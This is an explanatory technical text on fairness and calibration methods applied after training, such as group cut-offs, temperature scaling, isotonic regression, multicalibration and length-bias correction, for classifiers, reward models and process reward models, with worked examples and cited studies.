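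Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses belong to group A, which the system accepts more often, and 200 to group B. With t = 0.08, the cut-offs are 0.55 for A and 0.30 for B. B's cut-off moves four times as far from 0.5 because B has a quarter as many responses. Narrowing the gap in acceptance rates by one percentage point takes either 8 more rejections in A or 2 more acceptances in B. Rejecting a response that has a 0.55 probability of being acceptable adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 expected errors, so 8 rejections add 0.8. Accepting a response with a probability of 0.30 adds 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so 2 acceptances also add 0.8. If these increases differed, developers could achieve the same gap with fewer expected errors by moving one cut-off less and the other more.

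The calculation also shows that closing the gap loses more accuracy with each step, because the cut-offs move further from 0.5 and each changed decision is more likely to be wrong. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved this for a broad class of fairness criteria in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, a later paper that largely replaces the first. They also showed that resampling the training data or weighting the training errors by group can lead to the same optimal decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, then, the best possible result of constrained training is no better than that of group cut-offs, and the three approaches can differ only in how close they come to the optimum in practice.

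### Why calibration stays the same

ECE, the Brier score and log loss depend only on the model's probability p and the outcome y. The decision d comes afterwards:

d = 1 if p is at least the group's cut-off, and 0 otherwise

Changing the cut-off changes some decisions but none of the values of p or y, so all three measures stay the same. This also holds when choosing randomly between two cut-offs, and when calibration is measured within each group.

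For example, a model estimates the probability that a response is acceptable, and the system accepts the response if that probability reaches a cut-off. The model gives 0.7 to each of ten responses in group A and 0.4 to each of ten in group B, but half of the responses in each group are actually acceptable.

| | Cut-off 0.5 for both | Cut-off 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
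| Accepted in B | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 1 | 0 |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 1 | 0 |
| Gap in false-positive rates | 1 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Log loss | 0.747 | 0.747 |

Moving one cut-off took three fairness measures from the largest possible disparity to perfect equality, but the model is still off by 0.2 in A and by 0.1 in B, and the average of 0.15 is the same in both columns. The number of mistakes is also unchanged, because five wrong rejections in B became five wrong acceptances. Raising A's cut-off to 0.8 would have closed the gap equally well by rejecting everything.

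In this case the unequal treatment came from miscalibration, because all twenty responses had the same 50% chance of being acceptable. B's lower cut-off compensates for the model's underestimate in one decision but does not correct it for any other use. If the system displayed its confidence to users, it would still show 40% for responses that are acceptable half the time. Post-processing that replaces the probabilities, covered in the next section, could correct this.

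Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) found the same pattern in *KAISEN*, an audit of simulated medical data. They generated patients for 16 diseases, three times each, with a built-in disparity between patients with different kinds of health insurance, and trained models to predict who would fall ill. They recalibrated the probabilities within each group, then searched for group cut-offs that reduced the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. They allowed accuracy to fall by no more than 4% of its original value.

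| | Equalized-odds gap | Average ECE of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.064 |
| After recalibration | 0.518 | 0.058 |
| After recalibration and new cut-offs | 0.224 | 0.058 |

The last two ECE values are identical by construction, so they illustrate the proof but add no evidence for it. In the experiment, better calibration did little to equalize error rates across groups. Recalibration lowered the ECE in 33 of 48 runs but the equalized-odds gap in only 19, while the new cut-offs lowered the gap in all 48. Roy and colleagues warn that a report showing only the ECE would have made recalibration look like a success. Reporting only the gap would also be misleading, because it would hide any remaining errors in the probabilities.

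### What goes wrong with pairs

Unlike the two outcomes for a loan applicant, repaying or not repaying, the two responses in a preference pair have no natural order. With most cut-offs, the winner can therefore depend on which response is listed first. Suppose a system picks the first response if its reward margin is at least 0.5 and the second otherwise. If response X scores 1.2 and response Y scores 1.0, the margin is 0.2 with X listed first and −0.2 with Y listed first. Both margins are below the cut-off, so Y wins in the first case and X wins in the second.

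The same thing happens to every pair with a margin between −0.5 and 0.5. Swapping the responses turns a margin m into −m, so a consistent rule needs exactly one of m and −m to reach the cut-off. On close pairs, both fall short of a positive cut-off and both reach a negative one. Only a cut-off of zero, or a preference probability of 0.5, gives the same winner in both orders for every pair except exact ties, which it leaves undecided.

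Group-specific cut-offs therefore don't work for pairs as they do for loans. Suppose a fifth of group A's pairs have margins below 0.5 in size, and the reward model is right on 60% of them. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model always picks the second response on those pairs, which is right half the time on a symmetrized evaluation set. Accuracy on those pairs falls to 50%, and accuracy in A as a whole falls by 2 percentage points. Developers could use this to lower A's accuracy to B's, but they could raise B's to A's only if the model were wrong more often than right on B's close pairs.

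Changing thresholds can't correct the dialect results in the previous section, for the same reason. When a reward model scores a harmful response above a refusal, both scores belong to the same user and prompt, so the same threshold applies to both. Depending on the threshold, the system can accept both responses, reject both or accept only the harmful one, but it can't accept only the refusal.

### Uses that suit a cut-off

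Accepting or rejecting a single response involves no order to swap, but it requires a score with a fixed meaning. Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide one, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Developers can instead train a model on absolute labels such as "acceptable", or compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. For example, a system might replace its current answer only if a new one scores at least 0.5 higher. The two responses have different roles here, and the rule intentionally favours the current answer in close cases.

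**Bands of ties.** A system can declare the first response the winner if the margin is above 0.5, the second if it is below −0.5, and a tie otherwise. This rule is symmetric, so the order of the responses doesn't affect the result. In the previous section's worked example, calibrated margins were 2.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. A band of 0.5 for both groups would make every pair in B a tie and none in A. Narrowing B's band to 0.3 would give its pairs winners too, but their probability would still be 0.6. A later section describes some training methods that fit the width of such bands to graded labels.

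The tie band resembles the "reject-option" methods used with classifiers. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes these methods as applying a fairness rule only to cases near the decision boundary, where predictions are least certain. With preference pairs, a developer could send the ties to human judges.

**Filtering data.** Developers may want to train only on pairs whose reward scores clearly differ. A filter can use the size of the margin and ignore its sign, so the order of the two responses doesn't matter. In the worked example, using the same cut-off of 1 for both groups would keep all of A's pairs and none of B's, so the next model would learn nothing about B. Separate cut-offs for the groups would avoid this.

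Cut-offs can also affect probabilities indirectly when they are used to filter the next model's training data. The effect depends on the filter's rule. Suppose a reward model assigns a margin of 1 to each of 100 similar pairs, and people chose the response it favoured in 73 of them. A filter that keeps margins of at least 0.5 in either direction keeps all 100 pairs, so the share stays at 73%. A filter that keeps only pairs in which the *chosen* response leads by at least 0.5 drops the 27 pairs in which people chose the other response. The remaining labels are unanimous, so a new reward model trained on them would learn that people always prefer the favoured response.

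Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning do not use cut-offs, so an auditor's choice of cut-offs for a reward model has no effect on how the policy (the language model in training) develops. A cut-off would matter if a developer gave a reward of 1 to responses above it and 0 to the rest, but this would replace the original scores and discard all differences between responses on the same side of the cut-off. A later section examines Choi and colleagues' comparison of thresholds with fairness-constrained training of the reward model.

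### Separating prediction from decision

None of this is an argument against thresholds where a decision really is a yes or a no. Suppose that wrongly accepting an unacceptable response costs F, and wrongly rejecting an acceptable one costs M. If the response has a probability p of being acceptable, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × M. Accepting is the better choice when

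p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a wrong acceptance is four times as serious as a wrong rejection, the cut-off is 0.8. As long as the model's probabilities are calibrated, the decision-maker only has to specify the relative seriousness of the two errors. If that changes, only the cut-off has to change.

Group membership doesn't appear in this formula. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if scores are calibrated within each group, the same cut-off minimizes expected cost in every group, even if base rates differ. Separate cut-offs can therefore either compensate for a calibration error in one group, as in the example with twenty responses, or give up some accuracy for the sake of equality. Developers who don't check calibration by group can't tell which they are doing.

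Adjusting predictions after training to account for the most serious errors can work better than weighting those errors more heavily during training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays, counting a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one version of a neural network with these weights and another without them, then adjusted the second version's predictions to reflect the weights. The version trained without weights had the lower weighted loss after every pass over the data in all five runs. The unweighted approach also had an advantage with a different type of network that classifies everyday images.

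They explain that heavy weights reduce what the model gains from telling cases apart. With log loss and a weight of 99, the best prediction for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is q is 99q / (99q + 1 − q). This turns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 into 0.92 and 0.99, so a patient who is five times as likely to be ill gets nearly the same prediction. The experiments deal with costs rather than fairness between groups, and use images rather than text, so they support separating prediction from decision only in general terms. The argument also depends on calibrated probabilities, which a cut-off can't produce.

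### The evidence from 11,000 models

Researchers have proposed hundreds of fairness methods that alter the training data or the training objective, and many papers report that these outperform post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that the comparisons were often unfair. Post-processing had to equalize error rates exactly, while the other methods could keep more accuracy by leaving a small gap. The methods also started from base models of different quality, so one might outperform another only because its base model produced better scores.

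"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from a US census survey and one on the use of medical services. For each dataset, it trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, with different settings. The methods included ordinary training, two ways of altering the data and three ways of building fairness into training, combined with several types of model. The paper compared the models using a procedure it calls unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and chooses new cut-offs for the groups to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

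Suppose a constrained model has an accuracy of 78% and an equalized-odds gap of 0.05, while an ordinary model has an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 0.30. Neither model is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy to 80%, its scores are slightly less informative than the ordinary model's. The two can then be compared fairly by choosing thresholds that reduce the ordinary model's gap to 0.05 and checking whether its accuracy stays above 78%.

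On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set its cut-offs for each permitted gap size. Within the margin of error, this model matched or beat every other model at every gap size. Finding the cut-offs usually took a few seconds, while one of the constrained training methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary training.

The common summary of this result, "train normally, then set thresholds", slightly overstates it. In the main experiments, ordinary training produced the best scores on only two of the five census datasets. On two others, the best model used data from which the researchers had removed correlations with group membership, and on the fifth, it came from a constrained training method. Cruz and Hardt interpret these methods as having helped by making the scores more accurate. The study shows that group cut-offs are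 an excellent last step for a yes-or-no decision, but earlier steps may still help.

### Why it worked, and when it fails

A theorem by Hardt and colleagues explains the result. Suppose a score equals the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about a case, including the group. Once the score is known, the other details add no information about the outcome. Any fair rule that uses those details can be replaced by one that draws a random case with the same score and group and applies the original rule to it. The replacement has the same error rates in every group and the same expected loss, but it uses only the score and the group. Therefore, no fair rule can have a lower expected loss than the best fair rule based on score and group.

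Real scores are only approximately right, and the theorem has a version for them. For each group and each outcome, compare the share of cases above a cut-off under the real scores with the share under the ideal scores, and let D be the largest difference for any cut-off. The extra cost of using the real scores is then at most

2√2 × D

when each mistake costs at most 1. If D is 0.01, post-processing comes within about 0.03 of the best possible fair rule. Calibration alone doesn't make D small. A model that gives every case its group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing else, and post-processing it can't do better than guessing within each group.

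Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which post-processing fails badly. In one, half of all outcomes are positive, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a second feature, equally reliable in both groups, matches it 90% of the time. A classifier trained only to minimize mistakes predicts the outcome from the group and ignores the second feature. Its output is the same for every member of a group, so a rule based on it can satisfy equalized odds only by guessing, which is wrong 50% of the time. A rule that used the second feature alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time. Other percentages also produce this failure, as long as the group is the better predictor.

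The classifier failed because it kept only a yes-or-no answer. If the model had learned the full probabilities, they would have been as follows.

| | Second feature positive | Second feature negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group usually positive | 0.994 | 0.679 |
| Group usually negative | 0.321 | 0.006 |

Cut-offs of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would then accept exactly the cases where the second feature is positive. Post-processing would find the best fair rule, as the theorem implies.

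Training for probabilities isn't a complete safeguard. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit the model to a single feature and train it on squared error, which rewards accurate probabilities. The model again chooses group membership as its feature, and post-processing can again do no better than guessing. They conclude that, in general, training has to take fairness into account. Their recommended procedure for yes-or-no decisions still ends with post-processing, which removes some of the unfairness left after training with a fairness constraint.

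Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They suggest that standard methods for tabular data produce close to ideal scores, but they left text and images to future work. This is a serious gap for reward models. If a reward model ranks responses less accurately after a change of dialect that leaves people's preferences the same, its scores for users of that dialect are far from ideal, and the theorem guarantees little. A model that relies on a text's style and neglects its content has much the same problem as Woodworth's classifier, because changing the cut-off can't recover information missing from the score.

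### Later tests

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Cruz and Hardt's comparison on text, but related work shows that post-processing is at least practical for text. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) applied it to BERT, an early language model, on a task with 28 classes. The computation took about 40 seconds for the simpler criteria and 47 minutes for full equalized odds. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends the approach to commercial language models whose internals are inaccessible, and its tests include a dataset of online comments.

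The closest test on text is Surana (2026), *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, which compared ordinary training with two alternatives: giving some examples more weight and concentrating on the worst-served group. Ordinary training had an overall ECE of only 0.013 but was significantly miscalibrated for every identity group. Giving some examples more weight improved the ranking but increased the differences in calibration between groups. Concentrating on the worst-served group removed those differences by making the model about equally miscalibrated for all groups, with an ECE of 0.118. Surana then applied corrections after training, including separate cut-offs for each identity, and concluded that the corrected results retain the faults of the underlying model. This fits the theorem, in which the quality of post-processing depends on the quality of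 the scores.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) are more critical. They used 168,550 records from a Canadian college to test six corrections on a system that predicts which students will complete their programmes, working as if the college had bought the system and couldn't change the model. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and small marginalized groups remained poorly served. Two corrections helped groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. This was a mistake in choosing which groups to help rather than a limit of changing cut-offs, but a real college might not have noticed it.

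Changing cut-offs to meet a fairness requirement can also greatly reduce the number of good responses accepted when the total number of acceptances is fixed, as when a developer can keep only a certain number of responses for training. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that there is no upper limit on the factor by which equal opportunity can then reduce this number. Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 responses each, of which 100 are good, and the developer can keep 100 in total. The model identifies the good responses in A perfectly and can't tell B's responses apart. Without a fairness requirement, the developer keeps A's 100 good responses. Equal opportunity requires keeping the same share of good responses from each group, and random selection in B needs ten places on average to find one good response. About 91 of the 100 places therefore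 go to B, and only about 18 of the responses kept are good. The reduction factor grows as good responses and places become scarcer together. With 10 good responses in each group and 10 places, the developer would keep 10 good responses without the requirement and about 0.2 on average with it.

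## Changing probabilities and scores after training

After training, developers can move cut-offs, replace a reward model's probabilities with new ones (recalibration), or adjust the scores that produce the probabilities. Recalibration can correct errors that remain after moving a cut-off. Adjusting the scores can also change which response ranks higher.

### One temperature for every pair

The simplest recalibration method is temperature scaling, which divides every reward margin m by the same positive number T before applying the logistic function:

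new probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. To choose T, developers compute the margins on held-out pairs and search for the value with the lowest average log loss. The log loss of a pair is the same in either order, so it doesn't matter whether the dataset always lists the winner first.

In the earlier example, a model gave the responses it scored higher a probability of 0.9 but was right on only 75% of pairs. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Setting T = 2 halves the margin to log 3, which gives odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of exactly 0.75. The average log loss falls from 0.65 to 0.56 and the symmetrized ECE from 0.15 to zero. The fit needs little data because it estimates only one number. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the 75% is about 2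 percentage points.

### Curves with more freedom

Platt scaling is a logistic regression that takes the model's output as its input, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it. Applied to margins, it gives

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × m + b)))

The number a has the same effect as 1/T. The intercept b shifts every pair towards the response listed first or the one listed second. Swapping the responses turns m into −m, so it should turn a probability q into 1 − q, but that happens only if b = 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, two responses with equal scores would each have a 0.62 chance of winning when listed first, and these chances would add up to 1.24. If the dataset always lists the winner first, raising b always lowers the loss, and the fit moves towards giving every first response a probability of 1.

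Without the intercept, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling. An intercept makes sense when developers prompt a language model to compare two responses, because the model may favour whichever comes first. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't have this bias.

Isotonic regression requires only that the new probability never falls as the old one rises, so it doesn't assume a logistic curve. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the held-out examples by predicted probability and uses each example's label as its initial estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges their examples into one group and uses the group's average label as the new estimate. It stops when no estimate is higher than the next.

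| Original probability | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to these five entries | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to both orders of each pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The fit to the five entries changes a slight favourite's probability of winning from 0.55 to 0. Order symmetry rules this out, since it requires the new values for p and 1 − p to add up to 1. Entering each pair in both orders guarantees this symmetry. Swapping the order of every pair then leaves the data unchanged, so the mirror image of the best fit would fit equally well. Since isotonic regression has only one best fit, the two must be the same.

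Both fits assign a win probability of 1 to every response at 0.8 or above, based on two pairs. If one such response later lost a comparison, the log loss would be infinite. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* notes that isotonic regression can correct any monotonically increasing distortion but overfits more easily, and *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) warns of greater variance when the calibration set is small.

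With plenty of data, the extra freedom of isotonic regression can reduce calibration error further than temperature scaling does, as Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding DINO*. Their reward model for robots takes two camera images and a task description and returns a score. They trained it on pairs of states from 24 simulated tasks, using an existing reward formula to label the better state in each pair. They then fitted both corrections to score differences in one part of their evaluation data and tested them on another part. The ECE was 0.043 after temperature scaling and 0.001 after isotonic regression, so most of the error left after temperature scaling came from the shape of the curve, which no single temperature could fix.

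The setting suits isotonic regression unusually well because a formula can label any number of pairs consistently, and the fitting and test pairs came from the same collection. Human comparisons are scarcer and noisier. The model's ranking accuracy also fell from 0.93 to 0.51 on a task variation left out of training, partly because the true reward for that task is nearly all-or-nothing. A curve fitted on familiar tasks would have been badly wrong on that variation.

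### What recalibration leaves alone

Temperature scaling never changes which response is preferred, and neither does any other increasing map that leaves 0.5 unchanged, which order symmetry requires. Best-of-n sampling therefore selects the same response. Isotonic regression can create ties, like the three values of 0.5 in the table, but the original scores can break them. If a reward model scores a harmful response above a refusal because the prompt is in a different dialect, recalibration may lower the model's confidence in that wrong ranking but can't reverse it.

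A temperature also shrinks the effects of good and bad reasons for a high score by the same factor. Lin and colleagues therefore used rescaling as a control in their experiments with softened labels. They scaled down an ordinary reward model's scores until its average margin matched that of a model trained on softened labels, then compared how much each model's scores moved when the responses changed in length, sentiment or formatting. For one combination of labels and training objective, the scores of the model trained on softened labels moved less than the rescaled model's, so training had changed the relative weight of these features.

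In reinforcement learning, developers who tune the drift penalty β get the same language model whether or not they apply a global temperature first, because rescaling all the rewards has the same effect as changing β. The temperature matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide which pairs to send to human judges.

Isotonic regression has a different problem in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each response, because the adjusted probabilities may not match any set of scores. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model gives A over B and B over C a probability of 0.73 each, and A over C 0.88. If the fitted curve changes 0.73 to 0.60 and 0.88 to 0.85, the new probabilities correspond to score differences of 0.41, 0.41 and 1.73. No three scores can produce these differences, because the difference between A and C must equal the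 sum of the other two, which is only 0.81.

The conflict is general. Let h(m) be the new margin for a pair whose old margin was m. Scores exist for every set of responses only if

h(m + n) = h(m) + h(n)

for all margins m and n. The only increasing functions with this property are h(m) = a × m, which is temperature scaling again. Developers could look for scores that come as close as possible to the corrected probabilities, but that would bring back some of the error. Applying a curve to the individual scores would at least leave one number per response, but the result would depend on the arbitrary zero point. Cubing scores of 2 and 1 gives a margin of 7, while cubing 102 and 101 gives a margin of about 31,000.

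### Separate corrections for groups

Suppose the 75% in the example is an average over two groups of equal size. In both groups, the model gives the response it ranks higher a probability of 0.9, but its ranking is correct for 90% of pairs in group A and 60% in group B. This is the overconfident model from the fairness section.

| | Probability in A | In B | Pooled ECE | ECE within A | Within B | Parity gap |
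|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| T = 2 for everyone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| T = 1 in A, 5.4 in B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

A single temperature of 2 brings the pooled ECE to zero by making the model underconfident in A, where it had been exactly right, and leaving it overconfident in B. Separate temperatures calibrate the model in both groups. B needs a temperature of about 5.4, because its 60% success rate corresponds to a margin of log 1.5, or 0.41, and the original margin is 2.2. Both corrections give the same pooled ECE, so an evaluator using only that measure would have no reason to prefer separate temperatures, and one using only the parity gap would prefer the single temperature.

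Separate temperatures also affect reinforcement learning, because no single β can compensate for them. With β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, the trained model would give the popular response 90% of the time for users in A and 60% for users in B, compared with 75% for both under the single temperature.

To use separate temperatures, the system needs to know each user's group whenever it scores a pair, not only while developers are fitting the temperatures. If it has to infer the group from the text, mistakes in the inference become calibration errors. Temperatures are also harder to estimate for small groups. With only 100 held-out pairs from B, one standard error either way puts the success rate between 55% and 65%, which correspond to temperatures of about 11 and 3.6. Both rates are still much closer to the truth than the original predicted probability of 0.9.

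People and prompts belong to many groups at once, so correcting one group can worsen the calibration of another that overlaps with it. Multicalibration requires calibration at every probability level within every group of a chosen collection. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes an algorithm that repeatedly finds a group and probability level with too large an error and shifts those predictions by the average error. Shifting a share w of the pairs by their average error d lowers the Brier score by w × d². The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, even if later corrections partly undo earlier ones.

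*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to preferences. A language model judge read two responses and stated how confident it was that people would prefer the first. The researchers trained a correction on human choices, giving it the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two responses differed. The correction had to find groups with systematic errors by itself. They tested it on five datasets, each with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons, using prompts left out of the fitting.

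The new method reduced the median error by 64% for groups defined by the order of the responses, 60% for those defined by which response was longer, and 46% for those defined by whether the judge's own model family had written one of them. The best of the methods designed for particular biases reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, the new method also outperformed corrections that used one curve for all pairs. Giving it the groups explicitly lowered the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

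Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which temperature scaling could not have achieved. Suppose the correction reverses the judge's choice on some pairs and gives the new favourite a probability of 0.6. If the corrected probabilities are right, the new choice is correct 60% of the time and the old one 40%, so accuracy on those pairs rises by 20 points. The paper proves a version of this for approximate multicalibration, in which the gain has to exceed the remaining calibration error.

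However, a correction that uses the texts and thousands of human labels is partly a new preference model, so its gain in accuracy over methods that use no labels isn't surprising. The groups are defined by properties of the responses, not of the people who use the system. The researchers warn that lower group error doesn't guarantee fairness, because the method may miss groups that are absent from the data or that its summary of the texts doesn't capture. Its guarantees are also weaker for rare groups. Since the correction depends on both responses together, it generally leaves no single score for each response, like isotonic regression.

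A model can be miscalibrated on regions of similar inputs that have no obvious label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar searched for such regions on benchmarks that included Anthropic's human comparisons, where general-purpose language models predicted the preferences. The overall calibration diagram for one of these models, Qwen3-8B, showed only moderate errors, but the search found much larger ones, with overconfidence in some regions and underconfidence in others. Across all the models tested, temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often worsened it in regions where it had been good. Adjusting each probability according to the average error on similar inputs reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere. This method needs no group labels, but on preference pairs developers would still have to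 keep the probabilities consistent when the order of the two responses is swapped.

### Equal errors by withholding information

Correct probabilities for both groups leave the parity gap at 0.30. Calibrated equalized odds, the method of Pleiss and colleagues, closes it by setting the probability to 0.5 on a random share α of A's pairs. To lower A's average probability of the chosen response from 0.82 to B's 0.52, α has to satisfy

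α × 0.5 + (1 − α) × 0.82 = 0.52

which gives the 94% of withheld predictions mentioned in the fairness section. If the system picks at random on those pairs, its accuracy in A drops from 90% to 52.5%, and nobody in B is better served.

For ordinary classifiers, the method can equalize only one error rate, or one weighted sum of error rates, while keeping calibration. This limit doesn't apply to preference pairs, because their two error rates are symmetric and equalizing one equalizes both. But for the reward model to keep a single score for each response, the method must withhold information for whole prompts. Every response to a selected prompt would get the same score, so reinforcement learning would receive no signal on 94% of A's prompts.

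*BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents bias-mitigation methods for practitioners, describes the version in the fairness toolkit AIF360. This version handles two groups and assumes that the original model is already calibrated for each. For an overconfident reward model, developers would therefore have to fit the group temperatures before discarding most of what the model can predict about A.

### Process reward models and stale corrections

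For process reward models, which score partial solutions, the probability itself has an obvious use, because it tells a system how many solutions to try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. That is 7 attempts for p = 0.5 but only 2 for p = 0.9. A system that trusted a prediction of 0.9 when the truth was 0.5 would stop after two attempts, with a 75% chance of success.

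Park and colleagues measured such errors with a leading open process reward model and six language models. The ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, whose mathematics problems resemble those used for calibration, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. They tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the success rate in its bin. These methods helped when a weak language model made nearly every prediction too high, but typically failed on AIME. A correction based only on the old probability treats an easy and a hard problem alike if both have a score of 0.8.

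Their own method goes slightly beyond post-processing: they trained a new output layer to predict success rates they had measured on 500 problems. The layer predicts several quantiles, including a cautious value that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. Because it uses the network's internal state, it can give different predictions for two solutions with the same original score. The ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to below 0.10 on AIME.

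The AIME figures make calibration look better than it is. The smallest language model solved only 0.4% of those problems in a single attempt, so predicting failure every time would give a tiny ECE. With all bins weighted equally, the remaining error on AIME was between 0.13 and 0.40. On MATH500, the equally weighted error rose slightly for two of the six models.

The practical benefit is clearer. The table shows the share of MATH500 problems the system solved when it could try up to 64 solutions and chose among them using the original scores.

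| Language model | One attempt | Always 64 attempts | Adaptive, original probabilities | Adaptive, recalibrated | Attempts used after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% of the maximum |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% of the maximum |

The system stopped after about one attempt on nearly every problem when it used the original probabilities. Recalibration recovered most of the benefit of making 64 attempts, and the stronger model needed considerably fewer than 64 to get it.

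A correction fitted for one language model may be wrong for another. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

prediction − success rate of the model in use = (prediction − success rate of the model that produced the labels) + (difference between the two success rates)

If a strong model finishes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, a predicted success probability of 0.8 is accurate for the strong model but 0.3 too high for the weak one. Qiao and colleagues observed such overestimates when a 2-billion-parameter model continued the solutions, even on familiar types of problem.

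The remedy trains several output layers and a network that weights them by reliability. A final step, which needs no training, favours lower predictions by multiplying each layer's weight by e^(−prediction/β₂), where β₂ sets the strength of the correction. If two equally weighted layers predict 0.8 and 0.4, a β₂ of 0.4 lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.51. The full method reduced average ECE from 0.26 to 0.19 across four benchmarks of problems with images, and removing the final step made calibration worse on the benchmark where this was tested. The step relies on predictions being too high, and would make calibration worse if they were too low.

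The same problem arises for preference models during reinforcement learning. Developers fit a temperature to responses from the starting model, and training then moves the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. Anthropic's experiment with two reward models suggests that margins need more shrinking on later responses than on early ones. Updating the temperature would require new human comparisons of current responses, and eventually rescaling would not be enough, because the ranking would be wrong too.

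### Subtracting the effect of length

Many reward models score longer responses higher than their quality justifies. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects the scores without retraining and without any human labels. It assumes that a score is the sum of two parts:

score = underlying quality + bias that depends only on length

The method estimates the bias from how scores vary with length over a large collection of responses. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest the most weight, and takes the line's value at that length as the typical score. It repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to responses far from the line, and then subtracts from each response's score the typical score for its length.

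Suppose a response of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 800 characters scores 2.6. If the typical scores at those lengths are 2.5 and 1.8, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter response now ranks higher. Each response still has a single score, so swapping the responses in a pair still only changes the sign of the margin, and the margin between A and C still equals the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C.

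The correction largely removed the link between score and length. Over the reward models tested on RewardBench, the average size of the rank correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A version that first subtracts a fixed penalty per character raised the benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about 1 point. Language models trained on pairs selected with the corrected scores also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with the original scores, by about 9.5 percentage points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, so it is likely to favour a method that discourages long answers. Correcting the scores of 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

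None of these results shows that the probabilities became more accurate. The main experiments measured ranking accuracy, correlations and win rates, and the method never compares a probability with how often people chose a response. A reward model that is overconfident for reasons unrelated to length would remain overconfident.

The correction could even make calibration worse, because it assumes that the quality difference averages zero for any two lengths. People may really prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, perhaps because it answers more of the question. If the original model gives longer responses an average probability of 0.7, it overstates the preference by 0.1, and a correction that lowers the average to 0.5 understates it by the same amount. Multicalibration with length groups would bring the average closer to 0.6, but it requires human labels. Developers who want both a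 length correction and calibrated probabilities can subtract the bias first and then fit a temperature to the corrected margins, because the subtraction changes the margins and a temperature fitted earlier would no longer be right.

### Matching Chatbot Arena ratings

*CHARM* starts from its finding that reward models are biased towards some chatbots, scoring them much higher than their Chatbot Arena ratings would justify. The overrated chatbots had all been trained on preferences, so they may have learned the habits that reward models favour.
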